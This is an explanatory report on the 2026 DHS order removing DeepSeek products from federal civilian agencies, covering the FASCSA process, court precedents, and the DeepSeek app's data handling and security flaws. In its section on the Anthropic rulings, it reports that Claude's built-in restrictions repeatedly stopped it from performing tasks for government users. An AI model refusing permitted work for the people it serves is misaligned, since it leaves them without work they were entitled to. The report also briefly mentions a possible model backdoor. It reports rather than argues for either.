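# The security reasons DHS gave for banning DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies

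## What is DeepSeek, and what did DHS order agencies to do?

DeepSeek, whose full name is Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence, is a company based in Hangzhou, in eastern China. It develops large language models, the kind of artificial intelligence that answers typed questions, drafts documents and writes computer code. On 24 July 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), whose duties include the computer security of the government's civilian agencies, ordered those agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove any they already had. The order became public on 19 October. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin wrote in the order that DeepSeek's models present "multiple threat vectors" to agency systems, meaning routes by which harm could reach a computer system or its data. He was concerned that sensitive information could pass to China and that the models themselves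 might contain malware or other flaws.

The order covers both DeepSeek's phone app and the models that agencies can download, though these dangers depend a good deal on which one an agency uses. When an official types a question into the app, the app sends it to a server in China. An agency that runs a downloaded model in its own data centre doesn't need to send DeepSeek anything.

### The company and its models

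Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 with backing from High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund he had co-founded. The company drew worldwide attention in January 2025 with R1, a "reasoning" model, which writes out intermediate steps before answering. R1 cost little and roughly matched what American companies were then selling. In *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, a report for the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop, Johnson (2026) counts DeepSeek's models among the most popular and powerful Chinese models that anyone can download.

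DeepSeek's current models are V4 and V4.1, both from 2026. Low cost has remained its selling point, and Johnson's report notes "drastically reduced" costs for the model released on 24 April 2026. People who downloaded older models can still use them. A guide from Tech Jack Solutions distinguishes R1 from the newer V4 family and from the "distilled" variants, which are smaller models trained to imitate R1. It warns that a weakness found in one does not necessarily exist in the others, and that little testing of V4 has been published. The DHS order covers the company and everything it sells, so an agency cannot avoid it by choosing a different version. But much of what outsiders know about DeepSeek's security comes from tests on particular models, some of them now old.

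### What weights are, and who receives the text

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a relatively short program that does arithmetic with them. The developer sets the weights by training the model. During training, the model predicts the next fragment of a text, and the training software compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. The software repeats this an enormous number of times, and the developer then saves the weights in files.

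To answer a question, the program splits the user's text into fragments, turns them into numbers and passes those numbers through many layers of multiplication by the weights. This produces a probability for every possible next fragment. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The calculation runs on the machine that holds the weights, so the user's text must reach that machine, and whoever operates it can read and keep the text.

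DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, which makes them "open-weight", while leading American developers mostly keep the weights of their best models secret and sell access to the models. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and resell the material as long as they keep the copyright notice, and it used the same licence for its main language models through the rest of 2025. An earlier model, V3, first came out under DeepSeek's own licence, which allowed commercial use but prohibited military use. DeepSeek built the distilled variants on smaller models from Meta and the Chinese company Alibaba, so those companies' licences still matter for these variants.

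Anyone can download R1, but its 671 billion weights take up nearly 700 gigabytes at one byte each, so running it requires a server with several specialised chips. A distilled version with eight billion weights will run on a good laptop. DeepSeek cannot change or take back a copy of either model once someone has downloaded it.

An agency could therefore meet DeepSeek in four ways, with a different recipient for the text in each:

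- An employee uses the hosted service, that is, DeepSeek's own app, website or programming interface (a connection through which other software sends requests). DeepSeek runs all of these on servers in China and receives whatever the user types, along with the details of the user's account.
- The agency buys access from some other company that has downloaded the weights and runs them on its own servers. This is third-party hosting. The host receives the text, and DeepSeek receives nothing unless the host chooses to pass it on. A good deal then hangs on who the host is and where its servers stand.
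- The agency runs the weights itself, on machines it controls. With self-hosting the text stays inside the agency's systems, provided that the surrounding software does not send it elsewhere.
- The agency buys a product from another vendor, say a coding assistant or a document search tool, that has DeepSeek inside it. The vendor normally receives the text. If the vendor's software calls the hosted service, DeepSeek receives it too. If the vendor runs the weights on its own machines, DeepSeek does not. The person typing may have no way to tell which of these is happening.

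Semafor's *DeepSeek's hidden security risks foreshadow AI's future* explains that open models became popular with companies partly because a firm can run them on servers it controls, whether on its own premises or in the cloud. An agency that loads the weights onto rented cloud servers is still self-hosting, although it relies on the cloud company to keep the machines secure, as it would for any other software.

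### The two commands

Mullin issued the order, formally named Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), which lets the government exclude risky suppliers from its purchasing. Bot Mutiny's news article *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes much of the order's wording, including the two things agencies must do.

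The first command, exclusion, barred agencies from buying anything from DeepSeek or its affiliates as soon as DHS issued the order. Besides new contracts, the ban covers agency-approved product lists, service providers' equipment lists and e-commerce markets, because an official can often buy a small piece of software from an approved list or online catalogue without a competition for the contract.

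Second, agencies must immediately remove DeepSeek's products, its affiliates' products and third-party products built on "DeepSeek implementations" from their systems, or seek an exception. The work involved depends on which form of DeepSeek an agency has. To remove the hosted service, the agency only has to delete the app and block the company's internet addresses. A self-hosted model is harder to remove because its files may be on several machines, perhaps under a new name if someone has adapted it, and blocking internet addresses doesn't affect them. For another vendor's product, the agency may have to ask the vendor whether it contains DeepSeek.

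Both commands bind federal civilian executive branch agencies, which include departments such as Commerce and Treasury. DHS left out national security systems and systems for compartmented information (intelligence restricted to people cleared for a particular subject), which those agencies may also operate. The division of powers under FASCSA helps explain the gap. DHS can issue exclusions for civilian agencies, the Department of Defense for defence agencies and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence agencies, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025). The omission does not give agencies permission to use DeepSeek on those systems. Congress had already passed a law in December 2025 aimed at DeepSeek's use in national security systems on the intelligence side, according to Bot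 Mutiny, which cites TechCrunch.

The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes that private businesses and individuals in the United States can still use DeepSeek. But a company that sells to the government may now have a product that the government must remove.

### Exceptions and dates

An agency that wants to keep a DeepSeek product must ask in writing and give a "compelling justification". It might argue that removal would damage its ability to carry out a mission-critical function, or that the national interest favours an exception. It must also set out any other measures that would reduce the risk. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that helps defend civilian government networks, reviews each request and approves or refuses it in writing.

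The deadline for requesting exceptions may have passed before the public learned that the order existed. The order's cover lists 24 July 2026 as its original release date, and DHS filed the notice of it on 19 October, according to EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026). The Federal Register, the US government's official journal, published the notice the next day as document 2026-21447. Agencies had to request exceptions "within 60 days of the issuance of this order", according to Bot Mutiny, which observes that the notice doesn't explain how to count the 60 days. If the count starts on 24 July, the window closed on 22 September, 27 days before DHS filed the notice, and a vendor that first heard of the ban in October was too late to prompt its agency customers to apply. If the count starts with publication on 20 October, the window runs until 19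 December.

Johnson instead dates the letter in which Mullin ordered the exclusion to 26 June, and says agencies submit requests "60 days in advance". The June and July dates may be compatible, since Mullin could have signed a letter in June that DHS released in July, but neither Johnson nor Bot Mutiny mentions both. The reporting mostly supports July as the date of the order. *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*, a Reuters story carried by KSL, refers to a July memo, and Nagle's (2026) *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* also places the order in July.

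Bot Mutiny's version of the exception deadline is more credible than Johnson's because it quotes the clause directly. Johnson's version is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the order, because if agencies must remove DeepSeek immediately, there is no later event that a request could precede by 60 days. If the June date does turn out to be the date of issuance, a 60-day window would have closed on 25 August.

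### Steps before removal is complete

Although the order requires immediate removal, DHS evidently expected the work to take a while. Until agencies finish, Mullin "encouraged" them to monitor traffic entering and leaving their networks, add logging and controls on data exfiltration (unauthorized copying of data out of a system), and flag anomalous activity. Johnson reads this as protection in case DeepSeek had already compromised an agency's network. In the passage Johnson quotes, Mullin says only that the steps address risk until removal is complete.

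These measures suit some uses of DeepSeek better than others. Network monitoring works well against the hosted service because every question goes to an address that belongs to DeepSeek, so a security team can spot or block the connection. A self-hosted model does not need to contact the outside world, so any unexpected connection from its machine is worth investigating. Monitoring is harder when a vendor's product uses DeepSeek, because the agency can see its data go to the vendor, as expected, but not whether the vendor then forwards the text to China. The agency could learn that only from the vendor's own records or the terms of its contract.

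### How much did civilian agencies use DeepSeek?

None of the reports by Johnson, Bot Mutiny and Reuters states how many civilian agencies had DeepSeek products when the order took effect, or in what form. The available evidence is about earlier bans. Before the order, agencies decided for themselves whether to block DeepSeek, and the Department of Commerce confirmed in 2025 that it had done so. Reuters reports that the Navy and several states, including New York, Tennessee and Virginia, took similar steps. The Navy is part of the Defense Department, so this order does not cover it.

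Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies* summarises a Senate proposal that would have the White House budget office write standards for removal within 60 days of enactment. The proposal, too, targets the DeepSeek application, or any successor application or service from High-Flyer or a company that High-Flyer owns. That wording fits the hosted service much better than a downloaded model on an agency's own server.

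Because of the earlier bans, few employees in the agencies that adopted them were likely still using the app on official devices by July 2026. But the bans provide very little information about the other three routes. The weights are free to download, so an agency's researchers could have had a copy for a year without a purchase record, and a contract for a vendor's product does not have to mention DeepSeek. Agencies may therefore have had almost nothing to remove, or a fair amount that nobody had yet counted.

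## What reasons does the order give, and what evidence does it cite?

DHS gave its reasons in the section of the order headed "Summary of Risks from Source". The source here is DeepSeek. The regulation behind these orders, as reproduced on eCFR, defines a source as any non-federal company that supplies, or might supply, products or services.

Bot Mutiny quotes enough of the summary to identify eight separate claims. It also names three of the sources in DHS's footnotes: DeepSeek's privacy policy, a report by a House select committee, and a study of the DeepSeek iPhone app by NowSecure, a company that tests mobile apps for security flaws. It does not match footnotes to claims, so the pairings in the last column are based on subject matter.

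| Claim | How DHS puts it | Use of DeepSeek it concerns | Likely footnote |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's servers are in China | Fact | Hosted service | Privacy policy |
| Chinese law gives the state "extensive authority" to get into private companies' infrastructure | Fact | Hosted service, and any other host with machines in China | House committee report |
| DeepSeek collects personal data when a user opens an account | Fact | Hosted service | Privacy policy |
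| DeepSeek tracks and digitally fingerprints users | Possibility ("may") | Hosted service | Privacy policy or NowSecure's study |
| Prompts carry sensitive data to China | Possibility ("may") | Hosted service, including use by vendors | Privacy policy |
| The data yields "actionable intelligence" on Americans or government programmes | Possibility ("could") | Hosted service | House committee report |
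| The models contain malware or other security flaws | Possibility ("may") | Every use, including self-hosting | NowSecure's study |
| The iPhone app has "multiple critical vulnerabilities" | Fact, on the word of outside researchers | The iPhone app only | NowSecure's study |

DHS states directly how DeepSeek operates, such as where its servers are and what it collects from new users, but mostly uses "may" and "could" when describing harm. In the passages Bot Mutiny quotes, DHS does not report that China obtained a federal document through DeepSeek or that anyone found malicious code in one of its models.

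### The claims about data

Most of the claims form a single argument. Suppose an official pastes a draft contract into the app and asks for a shorter version. The draft goes to a server in China. DHS says Chinese intelligence agencies have the legal authority to access that server, and they could learn from the draft what the agency plans to buy and how much it expects to pay. The account details would also give them a name or an email address. Digital fingerprinting, which recognises a device by its particular combination of settings, software versions and other technical traits, could connect one person's questions even across separate accounts.

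The argument fails if any step fails. DHS asserts that the Chinese state has this authority, but the quoted passages give no example of the state using it on DeepSeek. If the model is self-hosted, the first step fails and the later ones no longer apply. DHS's wording seems to allow for this. Bot Mutiny paraphrases the claim about personal data as covering accounts on systems that DeepSeek hosts, and the claim about prompts as covering DeepSeek's own applications.

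DHS extended the warning about prompts to "U.S. government employees or vendors". A contractor's employee who pastes agency material into the app exposes it just as an official would, and so does a vendor's product that sends it to the hosted service.

### The claim about the models

Only one sentence addresses the downloaded files: "The models themselves may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities." It groups malware, which someone puts into a product on purpose, with vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses, often accidental, that an attacker can exploit.

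The public evidence for this sentence is weak. According to The Stochastic Parrot's *DeepSeek Order* (2026), the only research DHS cites for it is the iPhone app study. The app is a separate program from the model, so a flaw in how the app protects a user's text is a good reason to keep it off an official's phone, but it is not evidence about the model's weights.

The Stochastic Parrot also reports that the order's six pages never contain the word "weights" and never define "implementations", DHS's word for the DeepSeek technology inside other companies' products. It found no footnote to either of two evaluations of DeepSeek models by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement and standards agency. These findings need some caution because an AI system writes the site's articles. Software can reliably search six pages for a word, though, and none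 of Bot Mutiny's quotations from the order contains "weights". The NIST finding is less certain, because The Stochastic Parrot worked from a transcription of the footnotes and Bot Mutiny lists only some of them.

If DHS did leave NIST out, the choice is odd. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that NIST warned that year that DeepSeek's models pose risks to national security, and NIST had evaluated the models themselves. NIST also belongs to the interagency council that recommends these orders. DHS may have used the evaluations in its unpublished material, but a reader could not tell that from the public order.

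The quoted reasons also omit some familiar complaints about DeepSeek. The House report in the footnotes is apparently the one summarised in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025). That report also accuses DeepSeek of covert censorship and of building its model with stolen American technology, but DHS seems to have relied on neither charge. Nor does the order cite the September 2026 advisory in which three US security agencies accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of training on the outputs of American models, since the agencies released it 46 days after the date on the order. In any case, such copying mainly harms the American developers and doesn't make an agency's files less safe.

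The House report dates from April 2025, a year before DeepSeek's April 2026 model. Any claim about what the models contain may therefore not apply to the newer one, but the claims about Chinese law and the location of the servers don't depend on which model is used.

### What DHS had to show

Mullin did not have to prove that any of these harms had happened, because FASCSA (Title II of the *SECURE Technology Act* of 2018) lets the government act against a "supply chain risk". The law defines this as the risk that "any person may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data" or tamper in some other way with a product at any stage from its design to its retirement (41 U.S.C. § 4713). The person's aim must be to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the product's operation or the information on it.

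The words "risk" and "may" both concern the future, and there is a practical case for a test based on future harm. A competent spy tries to leave no trace, and by the time an agency can prove a breach, the data is gone. Losing federal business is also milder than a criminal penalty, since no supplier has a right to a federal contract.

The "any person" in the definition need not work for the supplier or a foreign government. A criminal who uses a security flaw in the iPhone app to read an official's questions would also be extracting data so as to surveil. This is probably the best way to fit ordinary security flaws into the definition, since its verbs mostly describe deliberate acts. The claim about prompts fits more directly, because the fear is that Chinese agencies would extract data. Planted malware is a clear case of an unwanted function.

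FASCSA also covers both the hosted service and the downloaded models, because it applies to software and to information technology, including "cloud computing services of all types". A removal order applies to what is on an agency's systems, however it got there, so model weights are not exempt because the agency got them for free.

Congress barred officials from issuing an order "based solely on the fact of foreign ownership" of a supplier that otherwise qualifies for federal contracts. The U.S. Code's *Title 41—Public Contracts* still contained this limit in 2026. DHS therefore could not base the order only on its description of DeepSeek as "a foreign, privately-owned company". It also needed its claims about servers, state power and software flaws.

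### From recommendation to order

The Federal Acquisition Security Council (FASC) starts the process. An official of the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, chairs it. Its other members come from the General Services Administration, DHS, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the departments of Justice, Defense and Commerce. NIST has its place through Commerce. The steps run as follows:

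1. FASC recommends an order. It must summarise the risk assessment behind the recommendation, discuss less intrusive measures and explain why they were not reasonably available.
2. FASC notifies the company. It names the criteria it used and shares the information behind the recommendation, so far as national security and law enforcement allow. The notice stays confidential until the government issues an order and tells the company.
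3. The company has 30 days from receiving the notice to send information and arguments against the recommendation.
4. The Secretary of Homeland Security reviews the recommendation together with any reply. The regulation, in FindLaw's copy, leaves it to the Secretary to decide whether to issue an order. If he does, he must notify the company and Congress, and DHS must review the order at least once a year.
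5. The company has 60 days from that notification to petition the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many cases against the government.

The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) says FASC notifies the company before making a recommendation, but under the statute it does so afterwards. Either way, DeepSeek should have learned of the case against it before Mullin signed the order. Bot Mutiny found no statement from DeepSeek in the Federal Register notice or in TechCrunch's report. Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, objected to "overstretching the concept of national security", but that is a complaint about the policy and does not answer the individual claims.

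The duty to discuss less intrusive measures is especially relevant to self-hosting. DHS could, for instance, have blocked the app but let agencies run the weights on machines with no internet connection. If FASC followed the statute, it must have explained why measures short of a ban would not be enough. That explanation may contain the government's main argument for removing self-hosted models, but FASCSA does not require FASC to publish it.

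### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

Bot Mutiny quotes DHS as saying it acted after reviewing FASC's recommendation "and affiliated evidence". It is unknown how much of this evidence goes beyond the public footnotes. A lawsuit would reveal only part of it. The government would have to file the record the Secretary relied on and give DeepSeek the unclassified part, except for privileged or otherwise protected material. Only the judges would see classified information, privileged law enforcement files and the results of foreign intelligence surveillance. The statute forbids releasing that material to the company or the public, even after the case ends.

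DHS may therefore have had more reasons than it published. The government might hold an intercepted message showing that Chinese officials read DeepSeek's logs, or a laboratory report on a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger is present. It might also have no such evidence. The secrecy weakens the case against the app less than the case against the models, because anyone can read the app's privacy policy or repeat tests of the app. For the models, the public order describes a possible risk and cites a study of a different program, so accepting that claim mostly means trusting DHS.

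The judges would strike down the order if it was arbitrary, unconstitutional, beyond the Secretary's powers or procedurally improper, or if it lacked "substantial support" in the record as a whole or in the classified material. They would not decide whether DeepSeek had spied on anyone. This review guards against an order with no evidence behind it, but an order that rests on a reasonable inference from Chinese law could survive.

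### The Kaspersky and Acronis precedents

DHS had already forced a foreign company's software out of civilian agencies once, under an older cybersecurity law. In September 2017 it issued Binding Operational Directive 17-01 against Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software. Agencies had 30 days to find Kaspersky products, 60 days to plan their removal and 90 days to begin it. DHS pointed to ties between some Kaspersky officials and Russian intelligence, and to Russian laws that let the security services compel the company's help. It also stressed antivirus software's broad access to a computer's files. In both the directive and the DeepSeek order, DHS based its case on what a foreign government could do.

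The Kaspersky ban is a closer precedent for banning DeepSeek's hosted service than for banning self-hosted models. Kaspersky's antivirus software ran on the agencies' own computers, but it still connected to the company to download updates and could upload suspicious files for analysis. Model weights on an agency's server have no such connection to DeepSeek unless someone builds one.

Kaspersky sued, but the courts never decided whether DHS had enough evidence. During the dispute, Congress passed its own ban on Kaspersky products across the federal government. The D.C. Circuit upheld that law in November 2018. It rejected Kaspersky's argument that the law was a bill of attainder, an unconstitutional statute that punishes a named party without trial, and accepted that Congress was protecting government computers. The court also dismissed the challenge to the DHS directive because the statute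 would have kept the products out even if Kaspersky had won that challenge.

FASCSA became law three weeks later, with its own notice procedure and route to court. DeepSeek would be in a somewhat better position than Kaspersky was, as long as Congress has not banned it from civilian agencies by statute. The December 2025 statute concerns national security systems on the intelligence side, so a court ruling that cancelled the DHS order would be of practical use to DeepSeek. If Congress passed a civilian ban before then, the case could end as Kaspersky's did.

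The intelligence agencies were the first to use FASCSA publicly. In 2025 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence barred intelligence agencies from buying from Acronis AG, which PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins* describes as a Swiss-based cybersecurity company, and ordered them to remove its products from their systems. The order took effect on 11 July and has no end date, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025), but the office did not publish it until 18 September, 69 days later. DHS took 87 days to file the DeepSeek order for publication, so agencies have twice had to obey a FASCSA order for more than two months before the public could read it.

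The Acronis case also confirms that a supplier need not come from a country that Washington treats as an adversary. The Stochastic Parrot lists "DeepSeek AG" among the names in the DeepSeek order. "AG" is the suffix of a German or Swiss stock corporation, so the drafters may have reused the Acronis text. Such a mistake would probably have no legal effect, because the order also gives DeepSeek's full Chinese company name.

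### The Anthropic rulings of 2026

The leading court decision on FASCSA's definition came two months after the date of the DeepSeek order and concerned an American company, Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to relax contract terms that prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, then designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

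Anthropic won in California. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) dealt with the designation under a defence procurement statute and described the government's record as "slim". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) recounts that Judge Rita Lin found the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic, with an "empty invocation of national security".

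The D.C. Circuit, which would hear a DeepSeek case, ruled against Anthropic on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding a risk under FASCSA. He pointed out that restrictions in Claude had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation then under way. The vote was two to one, and Anthropic was considering further review, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

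The judges disagreed about intent. Anthropic argued that Congress had aimed the definition at hostile states and other bad actors. The majority held that the government need not show a bad motive, and read "manipulate" as simply operating or controlling something with skill. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, in dissent, thought Congress had meant "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, agrees with Henderson and warns that the majority has turned a defence against foreign espionage into a way to put pressure on contractors. Its members have an interest in a narrow reading, but the concern is fair for a company that openly states what its product will not do.

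The disagreement probably matters less for DeepSeek, because even Henderson's reading covers dangers like secret access by Chinese intelligence and malware in a model. The majority's reading helps DHS mainly with accidental flaws, and under it the government would not have to prove anything about DeepSeek's motives. The court also gave the department extra deference on national security judgments, and DHS would surely ask for the same.

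The Anthropic decision does not settle every question about the DeepSeek order, partly because the two departments acted under different sections of FASCSA. The Department of War used section 4713, which lets the head of an agency exclude a supplier from that agency's purchases without FASC's involvement and postpone notice to the supplier in urgent cases. DHS used section 1323, which requires a FASC recommendation and has no such exception for urgent cases. The definition of risk and the standard of review are the same for both.

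A challenge might do best by separating DHS's order to stop buying DeepSeek's products from its order to remove them. Under section 1323 the government may exclude either a "source" or a "covered article" from purchasing, so evidence about DeepSeek as a company could be enough to stop agencies from buying anything it sells. The removal power applies only to covered articles. DeepSeek could therefore argue that DHS needs evidence about a self-hosted model before making an agency delete it, and that a study of a phone app is not enough. DHS could answer that a hostile state's influence over a supplier makes all of its products a risk. The Anthropic judges had no reason to choose between these arguments, because the evidence before them was about the product that the department had excluded.

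DeepSeek may already have lost its chance to make the argument. FASCSA required DHS to notify the company when it issued the order. The 60-day period for a petition ended on 22 September if DHS gave notice on 24 July, but it ends on 19 December if DeepSeek first received notice with the publication. The window for exceptions is uncertain for the same reason. Bot Mutiny's report of 21 October mentions no lawsuit. A vendor whose product contains DeepSeek probably cannot sue on DeepSeek's behalf, because Congress gave the right to petition to the party that receives the notice and barred almost every other form of review, including the bid protests that contractors normally use.

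## What happens to data typed into DeepSeek's own app?

Suppose a benefits analyst at a federal agency pastes case notes into the DeepSeek app on an iPhone and asks for a summary. The notes contain a claimant's name, date of birth, diagnosis and immigration status. DeepSeek describes much of what happens next in its privacy policy, last updated on 10 February 2026. Security researchers and regulators have worked out some of the rest.

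Most of what happens to the notes is part of how the service normally works, and they would go to China even if DeepSeek's engineers never made an error. Researchers have also found errors, such as a database with no password, but DeepSeek can fix those and the notes would still go to China.

### From the phone to the server

The analyst needs an account to use the app, so DeepSeek has some contact details before it receives any notes. When the analyst taps "send", the phone transmits the full text. DeepSeek also collects the phone's IP address, which identifies its internet connection, and "unique device identifiers" (DeepSeek, 2026). The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025), a German regulator, compiled a longer list from DeepSeek's own website. That list includes uploaded files, chat histories, location and the networks a person uses.

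Apps normally encrypt text on its way to the server, scrambling it so that only the phone and the server can read it. Someone on the same café Wi-Fi can then see that the phone is in contact with DeepSeek but can't read the text. Even perfect encryption would leave the text readable to DeepSeek, because the protection ends at the server.

DeepSeek asks users not to enter sensitive data about themselves or anyone else, including health, citizenship and immigration status, which covers notes like these. But the request only helps if the analyst reads and follows it, and the claimant never sees the app. Aleid Wolfsen, who chairs the Dutch data protection authority, warned in February 2025 that details users enter about other people could end up in China without those people's knowledge or consent, according to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026), a survey of how regulators responded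 to the company.

### Storage, sharing and training

DeepSeek stores the notes in China and keeps them for as long as the analyst has an account. The analyst can delete the chat or close the account, but DeepSeek reserves the right to keep data longer to meet legal obligations, defend itself in a dispute or serve a "legitimate business interest", such as improving its services. It sets no time limit. An agency that discovers the mistake can ask for deletion but cannot check that every copy is gone.

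DeepSeek shares data from its app with service providers and other companies in its corporate group, for purposes that include storage, security, analytics and model training. It may also share data with public authorities if it believes in good faith that this is necessary, so it is very important what Chinese law can require of the company.

DeepSeek can also train its models on prompts. The European part of its policy lists "User Input" among the data used for training, and Christakis and Raj found a similar statement about personal data addressed to users everywhere. Training on the notes would adjust a model's weights to better predict their text. A single document usually has little effect on the weights, but language models sometimes memorise an unusual sequence, such as a name followed by a case number, and repeat it to someone else. Because DeepSeek publishes its weights, it could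 not remove the memorised text from copies that people had already downloaded. This is a risk in principle, and regulators have not reported an example of it.

Since 17 March 2025 DeepSeek has let users opt out of having their data used for training, although accounts of what it offers Europeans conflict. Christakis and Raj wrote that the policy of 22 December 2025 gave Europeans no clear way to opt out. *DeepSeek and the China data question*, a later article by Christakis alone, quotes a right to opt out for European users and a setting labelled "Improve the model for everyone" that users can turn off. The later account is more convincing because it quotes the wording. Opting out affects only training, so the notes still stay on the server in China.

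DeepSeek has rewritten its privacy policy several times since the app became popular. Early in 2025, the policy allowed the company to share information with "advertising or analytics partners", according to Digiday's *A deep(er) dive into DeepSeek’s privacy policies*. The current version has no separate category for advertising partners. DeepSeek had added a section on European users' rights by 14 February 2025.

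It is less clear when DeepSeek first disclosed where it stores data. According to Christakis, the original policy, dated 5 December 2024, omitted this information. But in early 2025 the technology news site BGR quoted DeepSeek's privacy page as placing the data on "secure servers located in the People's Republic of China". BGR's quotation is better evidence than Christakis's summary, so DeepSeek probably disclosed the location before regulators intervened.

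### How a fingerprint identifies someone who gives no name

DHS warned that DeepSeek may track and digitally fingerprint its users. Fingerprinting recognizes a device by its combination of traits, which is often rare even when each trait is common. An app can often read a phone's model, operating system version, language, time zone and mobile network without asking for the owner's name.

Combining these traits quickly reduces the number of phones that match. Suppose, using invented figures, that one phone in 30 is the same model as the analyst's, one in 10 runs the same system version, one in 20 has the same language and time zone, one in 5 uses the same network and one in 50 has about the same amount of free storage. If the traits are independent, one phone in 1.5 million matches on all five (30 × 10 × 20 × 5 × 50). Real traits are correlated, since new phones tend to run new software, so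 more phones would match than this figure suggests. Adding an IP address would reduce the number again.

The fingerprint lets a company recognise the same phone later, even though it does not contain a name. If the analyst uses an anonymous account on Monday and signs in with a work email address on Tuesday, the company can link Monday's questions to that address because the phone's traits match. A company that receives data from several apps could also link the questions to the analyst if any of those apps had the analyst's name.

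NowSecure, the app-testing company whose study DHS cited, raised the subject because the iPhone app sent data to Volcengine, a cloud platform owned by TikTok's parent company, ByteDance. The app also lacked a privacy manifest, a file where Apple requires developers to declare what data they collect and why they use certain phone functions that could help with fingerprinting. In the European part of its policy, DeepSeek mentions "monitoring interactions and usage across your devices" as a way to improve its service. This makes DHS's claim plausible, at least for tracking. But a company can collect the same data to stop fraud or count its users, and none of this shows that DeepSeek uses fingerprints to identify anonymous people.

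An early version of the policy caused particular alarm because it covered "keystroke patterns and rhythms". The pauses between a person's key presses are fairly distinctive, so a company could use them to recognise someone who had switched to a new phone. DeepSeek told South Korean investigators that it had never collected this data in any country, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). DeepSeek said it had written the clause while still designing the service, and it removed the clause.

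### Flaws in the iPhone app

NowSecure (2025) published its analysis on 6 February 2025, shortly after the app reached the top of Apple's US download chart. Its researchers examined how the app worked and what it sent over the internet. They found several weaknesses that an outsider could exploit:

| Flaw | What it means | What an attacker would need |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek turned off App Transport Security | iPhones normally stop an app from sending sensitive data unencrypted. DeepSeek disabled this check for the whole app, which then sent some data in readable form | Access to the network, for example through a shared Wi-Fi connection |
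| The app used an outdated cipher, 3DES, with its key built in | The same key locks and unlocks the data, and anyone can extract it from the app | A copy of the app and the encrypted data |
| The app stored usernames, passwords and encryption keys insecurely | Someone could recover the login details and open the user's chat history | The phone itself, or malicious software running on it |

The security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reports that the app sent some data without encryption and used the weak cipher on parts of the replies from DeepSeek's servers. These two flaws are serious, but they don't establish that the app sent whole prompts, such as the analyst's notes, in readable form.

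A Chinese agency with access to DeepSeek's servers could read the notes there without using any of these flaws. The flaws could let others read the notes too, such as a criminal on a hotel network or a third country's intelligence service. Fixing the flaws would keep those others out but would not change DeepSeek's own access.

NowSecure advised organisations to remove the app from phones they managed and from employees' own phones used for work. It suggested that they instead run DeepSeek's model on their own machines, use a version hosted by a company like Microsoft, or choose a different AI product. It added that the model's built-in censorship would remain unless someone customised the model. DHS cited NowSecure but banned self-hosting, which NowSecure had recommended as a way to avoid the app's dangers.

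DeepSeek fixed some flaws during the South Korean inspection. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that it dealt with several that foreign media had criticised, and Christakis and Raj mention weak access controls around its development systems. Neither account mentions a fix for the built-in key or the disabled transport protection.

The age of NowSecure's study weakens DHS's case. The study was more than 17 months old by the date of the order, and developers often update phone apps every few weeks. Its findings describe the app of early 2025, and little public evidence exists about the version officials could have downloaded in July 2026. The flaws may remain, or DeepSeek may have fixed them all. DHS could have found out by repeating the tests, and perhaps it did but has not published the results.

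### The open database and the login code

An agency that keeps the app off every phone could still worry about how DeepSeek protects the data it has already collected. In January 2025 Wiz, a cloud-security company, found one of DeepSeek's databases open to the internet with no password. Fortune (2025) reported on 31 January that Wiz needed only minutes to find it. Anyone who found the database could read internal data and take full control of database operations. It held a large volume of chat history, and Christakis puts its contents at more than a million lines, including secret keys for the programming interface.

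DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz reported it, but could not recover any data that someone might already have copied. For someone like the analyst, the exposed database was probably the worst of the known mistakes. An attacker exploiting the iPhone flaws generally has to target one phone or one network, while anyone who found the database could have read many people's conversations at once.

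Another group of researchers found heavily obfuscated, or deliberately hard to read, code on the login page of DeepSeek's website. They deciphered it and found connections to computer systems belonging to China Mobile, a state-owned telecommunications company that the US has barred from operating in the country. An Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2025) on 5 February reported that the code "could send some user login information" to China Mobile. The code seemed to be part of the process for creating accounts and signing in.

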